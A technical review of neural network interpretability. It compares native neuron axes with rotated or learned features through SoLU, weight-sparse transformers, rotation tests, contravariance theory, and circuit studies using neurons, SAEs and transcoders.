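The team rated 60 neurons from each model for interpretability, without knowing which model each neuron came from. A rater spent one or two minutes on the texts that activated a neuron most, and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%. A model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU showed about half the improvement, so some of the gain did not come from competition between neurons. The new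 neurons included three for the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

Unfortunately, the LayerNorm also let suppressed features affect the rest of the model. It ignores the overall size of its input, so (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0) and (2, 0, 1, 0) give the same output. A researcher looking at the activations before LayerNorm would see almost nothing in the first case, while the rest of the model receives a full-sized vector. One member of the team sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word after LayerNorm than before it. He described the effect as striking, though he had not sorted the examples blind.

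Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU had probably made some features easier to find and hidden others. They also saw the recovery in performance with the added LayerNorm as circumstantial evidence for superposition, because the LayerNorm let the model spread features over neurons again. That inference is uncertain, since they had originally added the LayerNorm to help optimisation, and it may have done that too. They later became more pessimistic about their ratings because these covered only the strongest activations.

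### Models with almost no connections

SoLU encourages features to line up with neurons but leaves the residual stream free to rotate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed that freedom in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

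A limit on non-zero weights gives the stream a privileged basis, because rotating a matrix of mostly zeros usually makes many of them non-zero. In the invented example, a neuron that reads French along (0.6, 0.8) needs two non-zero weights, but only one if French lies on the first axis. Across every layer that reads or writes French, this difference strongly favours putting the feature on a native axis. In Gao and colleagues' models, the kurtosis of the residual stream rose as weights became sparser. They trained all the models with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the optimiser may account for some of the kurtosis, but not for its increase with sparsity.

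To test whether the models were easier to understand, the team wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of neurons and channels (coordinates of the stream or of an attention head) that could still do it when everything else was frozen at its average value. These sets had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the sets found in ordinary models with the same prediction loss. Freezing only the selected parts severely damaged performance on the task.

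In the quotation mark task, one neuron was positive on both kinds of mark and another was positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. In another task, a single residual channel held how deeply a list was nested. The model computed this as an average over all previous tokens, so two opening brackets would count for 0.2 in a text of 10 tokens but 0.02 in one of 100. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

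That prediction is stronger evidence than a plausible label because the team derived it from the mechanism before checking it. But they chose the three tasks they examined by hand because the tasks looked simple. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things, and even some units in the simple circuits had more than one meaning on ordinary code.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights in weight-sparse models, including a model by Gao and colleagues. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights had an explanation that passed the paper's checks, far more than in ordinary models.

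The sparse models have readable axes, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they don't expect such models to match the best language models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. In the ordinary model, the translated change is a direction that may involve many coordinates.

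## Rotation tests of whether native axes carry meaning

Gao and colleagues pushed features onto native axes by limiting the number of non-zero weights. To test whether ordinary training does something similar, researchers record a trained model's activations, rotate them, and compare how well single axes match an outside target before and after. The target can be a labelled concept, a neuron in another model or a recording from a human brain. Rotation keeps every distance between activation vectors, so a linear probe works just as well afterwards, but the match with single axes can change. If the match gets worse, the native axes carry something that arbitrary axes don't.

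An axis can be special because it recurs in separately trained systems, even if nobody can say what it represents, or because it lines up with a property people can name. De Varda and colleagues point out that the same test works for both.

The four invented texts from the first section show what the test measures. They contain French to degrees 5, 5, 0 and 0, and we can look for the single axis whose values correlate best with these numbers:

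| Axes | Best correlation of a single axis with French |
|---|---|
| Native | 0.51 |
| Randomly rotated (average over all rotations) | 0.73 |
| Rotated to fit French as well as possible | 1.00 |

Here the native axes do worse than random ones, so they have no special connection to French. In a real model's much larger space, a random axis is rarely close to any particular direction, so its correlation would usually be far lower.

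### An early disagreement about image classifiers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single units with random directions in a network that reads handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an image classifier. They collected the held-out images that most activated each unit, and those whose activations had the largest dot product with a random direction. Both methods gave sets of images that seemed to belong together. For example, the images for one unit were digits with a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning is held in the space as a whole rather than in its individual units.

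They judged the rows by eye and looked only at the strongest examples. A trained network tends to place similar images near one another, so the images furthest along almost any direction will have something in common. Finding a common feature shows that the space is well organised, but it's a weak test of whether some axes are better than others.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a score. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly marked pixel by pixel. They then scored each unit in four steps:

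1. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations.
2. Mark the image regions where the unit exceeds it.
3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept by the number that are either. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
4. If the best concept's IoU is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for it.

The cut-off is lenient. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 3,000 and the two overlap on 200 pixels, the IoU is 200/3,800, or about 0.05, which is enough for the unit to count as a lamp detector. The researchers summarised each layer by counting the different concepts that had a detector.

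"Network Dissection" tested rotations of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. After a random rotation, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. As the axes were rotated gradually from native to random, the number of detected concepts fell. A later layer can undo the rotation and give exactly the same answers, so a change in the network's ability to classify images can't explain the drop.

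A rotated axis is a mixture of all 256 units, so its strongest activations combine regions that would activate separate units for different reasons. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the work, reports that people accepted a written description for 194 of the 256 units in this layer, so most native units also made sense to human raters.

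The two results are compatible. The ten images that most activate a random direction can look alike even if the direction's strongest 0.5% of activations don't match any one concept in a labelled collection. Network Dissection is the better test of the axes because it uses more of each unit's activations and applies the same criterion to native and rotated axes. But it can only find labelled concepts, so it might miss something coherent that a rotated axis tracks.

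### Whether separately trained networks choose the same axes

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether a network can adapt to a rotation. In a small image classifier with 92% accuracy, they rotated the inputs to one layer's nonlinearity, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. When they did this to successive layers, the error rose about as much as when they gave the frozen layers random weights. Later layers can't fully undo a rotation before the nonlinearity, as the ReLU example in the second section showed, but they could undo one after it, like Bau and colleagues' rotation.

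Brown and colleagues then compared networks trained from different random starts, matching their neurons one to one to make the pairs agree as closely as possible. The agreement hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. In all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks agreed less than two untrained ones. So a network depends on its axes, but another training run can produce different ones and perform equally well.

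Two networks agreed much better when the second began with frozen copies of the first network's two earliest blocks and only its remaining layers were trained. This held for a convolutional network and a vision transformer, both of which have residual connections. Early layers may therefore help determine which axes the later ones use.

Most popular ways of comparing networks give the same result after any rotation, so they can't detect whether individual units match. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduces a measure that depends on the axes and works for networks of different sizes. The paper reports that the tuning of individual units, meaning their pattern of responses across inputs, is more similar across separately trained networks than expected by chance, even in deep layers.

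Their paper also identifies a problem with a simpler method that matches every unit to its best partner and lets several units share one. Suppose that network X has units with tuning a and b, network Y has units with tuning c and d, and a wider network Z has all four, with no correlation between different tunings. The simpler method gives X and Y perfect scores against Z, although X and Y have nothing in common. Soft matching gives equal weight to every unit in each network, and it scores X against Z at 0.5. The simpler method can therefore make a wide network look similar to very different networks, which matters for the study of language models described next.

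### Twelve language models

de Varda and colleagues ran the rotation test on 12 language models from six families: four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of Mamba, and one model each from Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia. The largest has 3 billion parameters. Mamba isn't a transformer, but it too passes a running vector from layer to layer. The study looked at the residual stream, where the 2021 argument gives no reason to expect meaningful axes.

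For every sentence, the team averaged the stream vectors over its tokens. They left out the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because these vectors were often orders of magnitude longer and had inflated the results. They then scored each model against a target in two steps:

1. On one part of the sentences, match each target unit to the stream axis that correlates with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively.
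2. On sentences held out from the matching, compute the correlation for each matched pair, and average over all target units.

The scoring method lets several target units share an axis, which favours wide networks. But the team compared each model with a rotated version of itself, which has the same width, so this bias should affect both scores about equally. They averaged over ten random rotations and also used gradient descent to search for the rotation with the highest score.

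The first target was another language model's stream. The team used 627 sentences to compare Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random start. The second target was a set of brain scans, published by Pereira and colleagues in 2018, of people reading the same sentences in two experiments. Each target unit was a voxel (a small block of brain tissue) in the regions that process language.

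| Target | Native axes | Randomly rotated axes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 | about 8% |
| Brain scans, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 | about 17% |
| Brain scans, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 | about 27% |

The native axes scored higher than rotated ones in all 12 pairs of models and for all 12 models in both brain experiments. The two Pythia models that differed only in their training run matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score about as much as it lowered the scores of pairs from different families. So the native axes agree slightly even across designs, and a shared architecture doesn't strengthen the effect much.

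The brain correlations are tiny partly because the scans are noisy. Even in the voxels the team selected as most reliable, responses to the same sentences in different sessions correlated at only 0.089 in one experiment and 0.131 in the other. The result also depends somewhat on the method. When the team counted only positive correlations as matches, the advantage in the second experiment became marginal, which they traced to an oddity in the late layers of GPT-2 XL.

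The third kind of target was a set of linguistic properties with labels or ratings from people:

| What an axis has to track | Native score minus rotated score | Models in which native axes did better | Score with one best rotation for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an invented word has the right ending | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
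| Whether a thing is in the right category (caterpillars among insects or gems) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| How strongly a word relates to each of six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.58 |
| How pleasant, arousing or dominant a word's meaning is | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The effect appears at more than one level of language, though a quarter of the models showed no advantage for emotional ratings. De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical" because they do better than random axes but much worse than the best ones.

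### How much the gaps mean

For the linguistic properties, the gap between the native axes and the best rotation is less informative than it looks. A rotation can turn an axis onto any direction, including the one a linear probe would find. The table's five rows cover 23 properties, and the streams have hundreds of dimensions or more, so a single rotation can give each property nearly its own best axis. These scores mainly show that the properties have good directions, which earlier probing had already suggested. Agreement between models is a harder test because one rotation has to fit hundreds of units at once, and the best rotation did much better than the native axes there too.

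In the brain data, the native axes come closer to the best rotation. Across all language voxels, without selection for reliability, the larger experiment's scores were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. In the smaller experiment, the scores were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both experiments, the native axes scored about a third of the way from random axes to the best rotation.

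The strongest part of the evidence is its consistency. All 12 models favoured the native axes, which would be very unlikely by chance if the axes were arbitrary. The 12 results aren't fully independent, though, because four of the models are sizes of GPT-2, three are sizes of Mamba, and every comparison between models involves Pythia-160M. The effect also appeared at each of four depths, with a positive average gap for every target.

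Unequal variance across coordinates might explain some of it. If a few coordinates vary far more than the rest, a random rotation mixes them into every axis, so the rotated axes resemble one another and there are fewer distinct ones to match. Standardising the coordinates before rotating them would prevent this, but it is unclear from the description of the method whether the standardisation came before or after the rotation.

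The effect is small, which helps to reconcile it with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the stream's native axes were no more interpretable than random directions. A difference in correlation of a few hundredths could easily go undetected in scores for written explanations. De Varda and colleagues' result therefore gives some support to studying single coordinates, but doesn't suggest that a researcher could read a model's features from them.

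It also does not show that later layers use the axes. De Varda and colleagues trained a linear readout for each linguistic property. In every model, the kurtosis of the readout weights was higher for native axes than for rotated ones, meaning the weight was concentrated in fewer coordinates. They suggest that this concentration limits interference between features, but say they did not test this. They also fitted the readouts themselves after the models were trained, so the models' later layers may read the properties differently.

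### When the advantage appears

To test whether the effect comes from the architecture or from training, the team compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points during training. The pairs came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and the two models in each pair differed in their random initialization and the order of their training data. The average difference between native and rotated scores was 0.003 before training, which isn't reliably different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. It grew at all five sizes, mostly after about step 30,000 of 143,000.

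In the four larger sizes, overall agreement between the models in a pair peaked within the first 2,000 steps or so, fell, and partly recovered, while the advantage of the native axes slowly increased. The advantage therefore does not come only from the two models becoming more alike.

De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may be responsible, because it rescales the update to each weight separately, including the output weights of the MLP layers. If a stream coordinate got most of its input from a few neurons, it could inherit their tuning, and if those neurons recurred in other models, the coordinate would too. They did not test any step of this explanation. Repeating the comparison on models trained with OrthoAdam, which removes Adam's preference for the native axes, would be one test. If Adam is the cause, the advantage should shrink.

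It also isn't clear how the effect changes in much larger models, since the study stops at 3 billion parameters and its training data at 410 million. De Varda and colleagues report that Khosla and colleagues (2026) found native axes much closer to the best rotation in image and sound networks, and in the parts of the brain that process sight and sound. They suspect that language models have to reuse the same vector for more kinds of information, which would leave less room for each axis to represent a single property.

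### A theory of which axes should be shared

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives mathematical conditions under which separately trained networks must share axes. The name comes from the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. The paper calls two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's activations into the other's. It calls them strongly aligned if each axis in one network corresponds to an axis in the other, apart from order and scale.

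Their first theorem proves that weak alignment at two successive layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, for every neuron that the task uses. The proof relies on the bends that ReLU creates. Suppose network A applies ReLU to two inputs, z₁ and z₂. The next layer's input can bend only where z₁ = 0 or z₂ = 0. If network B applies ReLU to the same inputs after a 45-degree rotation, its bends lie where z₁ = z₂ or z₁ = −z₂. No linear map can move a bend or smooth it away, so the two networks' next layers can't be weakly aligned. Weak alignment there requires the bends to coincide, which means the neurons' axes must match.

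The theorem implies that if a task requires at least m of a layer's d neurons, at least a fraction m/d of the axes must match between two such networks. For instance, if the task needs 2,000 of a layer's 3,072 neurons, at least 65% of the axes must match. A second theorem shows that if two networks with no redundant neurons are weakly aligned at the final layer, their axes also match in the earlier layers, apart from exceptional cases. Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions of both results for networks that are only approximately aligned.

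In transformers, the theory predicts that different models share axes inside their MLP layers. In attention layers, whole heads should correspond between models, but the coordinates within a head can differ. The residual stream should be only weakly aligned, because it has no nonlinearity acting along its native axes. These predictions agree with the 2021 classification. The theory also offers a reason why neurons recur in different models, which the 2021 argument did not.

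Evidence from language models is less favourable to the prediction about neurons. In Gurnee and colleagues' 2024 survey, only a few percent of GPT-2's neurons had a close match in separately trained copies of the model. This is consistent with the theorems if the copies are far from weakly aligned, or if the task needs only a small share of the neurons. Yamins and Nayebi think tasks often need a moderate or high share, since larger models keep improving, but they offer this as a reasonable guess and call for measurements. Voita and colleagues found many dead neurons in the largest OPT model, which suggests that the share needed can be low.

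The theory doesn't predict the small advantage that de Varda and colleagues found in the stream, but this result doesn't contradict the theorems, which establish the agreements that a hard task forces. An optimiser could produce further agreement. If Adam passes the neurons' tuning on to the stream, rotation should hurt the match much more for MLP activations than for stream vectors in the same models, but de Varda and colleagues measured only the stream.

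## Circuits traced through neurons compared with learned features

A rotation test can show that an axis matches something outside the model, but not whether a model's answer depends on a few axes or on nearly all of them. Researchers can test this by searching for the smallest set of units that still produces a behaviour with everything else switched off. In recent years they have mostly used sparse dictionary features as the units, because they expected sets of neurons to be too large to understand. In 2026, Arora and colleagues found sets of neurons as small as those built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

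### How researchers score a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task. Its nodes are units such as neurons or dictionary features, and its edges are the influences between them. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes, so Llama 3.1 8B has about 2.3 million neuron nodes for a five-token sentence.

To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues ran the model with every node outside the circuit fixed at its average activation over a data set, a method called mean ablation. A neuron fixed at its average carries no information about the current sentence, such as whether its subject is plural. Setting the neuron to zero would also remove this information, but later layers may rarely receive that value.

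The main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The score m is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. It is measured for the whole model, for the model with all nodes ablated ("none"), with only the circuit intact ("circuit"), and with only the circuit ablated ("rest"):

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

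completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model and 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6 and the rest of the model gives 1.8, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.2. Completeness is needed because a model may have two routes to the same answer. A circuit that contains only one of them can be perfectly faithful, but ablating it will lower m only slightly.

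### Estimating each neuron's effect

Ablating millions of nodes one at a time would take too long, so researchers estimate their effects from gradients. One backward pass gives the rate at which m changes with each node's activation. The simplest estimate multiplies this rate by v − v′, where v is the node's activation on the sentence and v′ is its activation on a counterpart with a singular subject.

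The simple estimate fails when a neuron's effect levels off. Suppose that m rises by 1 for each unit of activation up to 2 and then stays flat, and that the activation is 0 on the counterpart and 4 on the sentence. The rate at 4 is zero, so the estimate is zero, although the neuron raised m by 2. A method called integrated gradients averages the rate along the way:

score = (v − v′) × average of ∂m/∂v between v′ and v

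Here the average rate is 0.5, and 4 × 0.5 gives the correct 2. Arora and colleagues used ten points along the way, which takes ten backward passes.

They also used RelP, a method that needs only one. They developed it at about the same time as Jafari and colleagues, who published it under that name in 2025. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on the text as usual.
2. Treat some of the values from that run as constants, namely the attention weights, the scale that each normalisation divides by, and the sigmoid factor inside each gated neuron.
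3. Compute the gradient through what remains, and halve it wherever the model multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input.

The neuron that strengthens *review* before a verb shows why the halving is necessary. Its gate reading was 5 and its *review* reading was 2, which gave an activation of 9.9. With the sigmoid factor held constant, the activation is proportional to the product of the two readings. Multiplying each reading by its gradient therefore gives 9.9 for each, or twice the activation in total. Halving gives each reading a credit of 4.97, so the credits add up to the activation. Without this rule, the score would double each time a path passed through a gated layer.

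The simplified model serves only to rank the neurons. Arora and colleagues ran the ablations that test a circuit on the original model.

### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

For each of four sentence templates, Arora and colleagues ranked the nodes on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. When they ranked nodes with integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of coordinates of the MLP output. Earlier circuit studies had used these output coordinates, which have no privileged axes, instead of neurons.

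The rotation argument suggests why the choice between neurons and output coordinates matters so much. In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron adds a vector of 4,096 mostly nonzero numbers to the stream. Preserving its contribution takes one node if the nodes are neurons, but could take thousands if they are output coordinates. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference. Randomly rotating the MLP activations and tracing the circuits again would test this directly.

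With integrated gradients, neurons still did somewhat worse than SAE features. RelP closed the gap, and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The neurons' advantage over output coordinates also held in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, and when the researchers ranked nodes without counterpart sentences.

Subject-verb agreement is a favourable case for tracing circuits through neurons. Grammatical number matters in almost every English sentence, and in the toy models of superposition, common and important features got their own neurons. Rarer knowledge may be spread across more neurons.

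A small circuit can also be hard to interpret. One of the most important neurons in the agreement circuit activates negatively on plural subjects in English, and its positive activations include forms of the verb "can" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another activates with one sign on the English word "it" and with the opposite sign on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Both have something to do with number or agreement, but a short label would leave out much of what activates them.

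The edges are harder to interpret than the nodes. Arora and colleagues estimated the direct effect of one neuron on another by blocking the gradient through the MLP layers in between. This resembles the virtual weights described in 2021, with the normalisation scales fixed at their values for a particular text. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 0.8.

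### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

The second test was a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had studied it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using learned features in one of the company's models, and found groups of features for both the intermediate step, Texas, and the answer. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

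RelP picked out 257 neurons for this question. From these, the team chose by hand 23 whose automatic descriptions, from Choi and colleagues, seemed especially meaningful. The 23 neurons fell into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The match is less surprising because the team already knew the six groups when choosing the neurons. Some labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds mainly to words ending in "un".

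Steering gives better evidence. The team multiplied the activations of each group by a number between −4 and 4 and checked whether the answer changed as the group's label implied. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named another state's capital. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer, perhaps because other neurons do the same job or the label is wrong.

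Arora and colleagues then varied the activation of the most important "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of this kind. On more than half of them, changing this one neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Huang and colleagues had found no such effects when they swapped the activations of single neurons in GPT-2 XL, but they chose neurons by their descriptions, while RelP selects neurons by their estimated effect on the answer.

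The main limitation the team acknowledges is circuit size. Even for a one-line question, a fairly complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so researchers need ways to group neurons and better descriptions of each group. The team also excluded 12 neurons from its circuits by hand.

### Thresholded neurons as a dictionary

If neurons can replace SAE features in circuits, they should also do well on tests designed for dictionaries. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested neurons on SAEBench, a set of such tests. They treated an MLP layer as a dictionary that the model already has, with each neuron's activation as a feature's activation and its output vector as the feature's direction. In one version, they kept only the ten most active neurons for each token and set the rest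 to zero.

The table gives results for the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The description score is similar to the one Bills and colleagues used, except that the language model predicts only whether a unit is active, not how strongly. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of sparse probes. Separation measures how cleanly the units separate two properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession.

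| Units | Variance explained | Description score | Probing accuracy | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| All neurons | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Neurons with random weights | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.05 |

Ye and colleagues concluded that SAEs have only a minimal advantage over neurons, although the SAE scored more than four times as high on the separation test. This difference is hard to interpret because they consider the test unstable and the SAE's score varied greatly between settings.

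Thresholding to the ten most active neurons raised the description score almost to the SAE's level, probably because the summary no longer has to cover weak activations. But the discarded activations account for three quarters of the variance in the layer's output. In the last row of the table, neurons with random weights also score higher on probing than the ten most active trained neurons, so a high probing score is weak evidence that a unit represents anything the model learned.

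One of the researchers also inspected 50 units of each kind from Gemma 2 2B without knowing their source, using the ten texts that activated each unit most:

| Units | Surface pattern, such as one word | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten most active neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

This rater found no clear pattern in 70% of the SAE features. The study covered one layer of a small model, and Ye and colleagues looked only at the strongest activating examples. Earlier surveys had found that such examples are a poor guide to the rest of a neuron's activity.

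### Transcoder features that copy neurons

The transcoder had the most readable features in that comparison. It is also the learned dictionary closest to an MLP layer in design. Researchers train it like an SAE, but to predict the layer's output, ŷ, from its input, x:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

ŷ = W_d f + b_d

A transcoder has the same general form as an MLP layer, but it has far more units, and each is active far less often. Because it replaces the whole layer, researchers can trace a circuit from one feature to another without passing through any neurons.

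In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski asked how many transcoder features are simply neurons. They first had to give each gated neuron a single input direction, since it reads two. When a neuron is strongly active, its activation is roughly the product of its two readings, g and u, so it changes fastest along

u × (gate vector) + g × (other input vector)

If g and u are of similar size, the neuron's input direction points along the sum of the two vectors when the activation is positive and along their difference when it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its row of W_e matches one of these input directions and its column of W_d matches the same neuron's output vector, each with a cosine similarity above a cut-off of 0.6 or 0.7.

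Such a match can't be due to chance, but it can be far from exact. At a cosine of 0.7, about half of the feature's squared length lies in directions orthogonal to the neuron's.

Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries, but they are active more than ten times as often as other features on average. Their share of all activations depends on the model, the layers and the cut-off. Here are four of the 13 published transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined:

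| Model | Share of dictionary, one layer, cut-off 0.6 | Share of activations, same layer and cut-off | Share of activations, average over second half of model, cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6% | 58% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 83% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 65% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4% | 47% | 14% |

The first two columns come from a layer two thirds of the way through each model. At that layer, neuron features account for a much larger share of activations in the largest Gemma model than in the smallest, but most of the difference disappears with the stricter cut-off and the wider range of layers. In circuits traced through transcoders, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one transcoder. In early layers they made up at most a third, which fits the evidence that early layers rely more on superposition.

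### Do the other features describe the layer?

A transcoder feature that matches no neuron could be a real combination of neurons or an artefact of training the transcoder. To distinguish these, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of each layer and its transcoder. A Jacobian is the matrix that gives the change in each output coordinate for a small change in each input coordinate. If a transcoder computes its output the way the layer does, the two Jacobians should be similar. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, their cosine similarity was about 0.3. The features that match neurons reached the same value on their own, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05.

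This suggests that the other features add little to an explanation of the layer's local behaviour. However, the test covers only small changes to the input, and a feature could matter more under a large intervention.

Recurrence across training runs gave a less consistent result. In TopK transcoders, about half or more of the features that reappeared in a second run were neuron features. In a JumpReLU transcoder, which gives each feature its own learned threshold, about 67,000 of 262,000 features reappeared, but the whole dictionary had only about 13,000 neuron features. So at least four fifths of the recurring features matched no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they can't explain this group, and it weakens their claim that neuron features are the only stable part of a transcoder.

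They also found that in TopK training many of the other features stay close to their random starting values, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to those values. In the JumpReLU transcoder they checked, most of the active features moved far from their starting values, whether or not the features matched a neuron. Some of what looks arbitrary in a transcoder may therefore come from how it was trained.

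Addition in Llama 3.1 8B has been studied through both neurons and learned features. Feucht and colleagues traced it to 28 neurons in one layer, and setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy from about 94% to 24%. In a transcoder for the same layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski later found 87 features that write to the same small subspace. Of these, 63 were closely aligned with the neurons and 24 less so.

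| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 closely aligned features | 75.2% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |

Removing only the 24 weakly aligned features had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts. But removing them along with the other 63 cut accuracy by 45 points more than removing the 63 alone. They may act as a backup when the closely aligned features are missing, the kind of redundancy the completeness score is meant to reveal.

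### The scorecard

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with each layer's most active neurons on several tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping the model's predictions the same when the units replace its MLP layers | neurons better, after a correction |
| Rebuilding the MLP layer's output | transcoders better |
| Detecting a property with a single unit, 113 tasks | neurons equal or better in all the models tested |
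| Finding a unit for a particular two-word phrase | transcoders much better |
| Sorting test with the strongest examples | about equal |
| Sorting test with examples from the whole activation range | transcoders better |
| Share of a circuit explained by its units | the best transcoders better, others not |

The result in the first row is the opposite of an earlier finding. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, found neurons worse than transcoders both at rebuilding a layer's output and at preserving the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. When they kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the rebuilt output was less accurate than always predicting the average output.

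They then trained a linear map that adjusts the output of the remaining neurons. With this map, the predictions stayed closer to the original model's than with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero if two models assign the same probabilities to every token. The rebuilt output itself was still much less accurate than a transcoder's.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the map was trained partly to lower the KL divergence and the transcoders were not. A fairer test would fine-tune both. Even so, a single linear map per layer adds no nonlinear units, so the result does show that the most active neurons hold most of the information the later layers need.

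In the sorting test, a language model sees ten text excerpts for each of two units and decides which unit a further excerpt belongs to. When the excerpts are those that activate the units most strongly, the model does about as well with neurons as with transcoder features. When they are drawn evenly from the whole activation range, its accuracy drops noticeably more for neurons. This helps explain why neurons can appear to have one clear meaning in one study and several in another. Transcoder features that match neurons are active only about a third as often as those neurons, so a transcoder seems to keep a neuron's clearer uses and leave out some of the others.

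### Concepts that no single neuron holds

Two-word phrases show the clearest difference between neurons and transcoder features. For each of 1,500 common phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the unit in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that detected it best, then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that activated that unit most strongly. It did for 76% of the phrases when the units were transcoder features, and for almost none when they were neurons. Eight neurons together could still detect the phrases almost perfectly, as Gurnee and colleagues had found for "social security".

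Neurons did better in Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many separate small MLP layers, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The strongest example contained the phrase 20% of the time. This may be because the model has many more neurons and uses few of them at a time, but one model is too little evidence to be sure.

A smaller case shows how a learned feature can be cleaner than the neurons it comes from. Asked to translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activates three neurons in one layer. The first responds to "red" and also to "transparent", the second to various colours, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". One transcoder has a feature that responds only to "red". Its output direction is roughly

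0.68 × (first neuron) + 0.38 × (second neuron) + small amounts of two others

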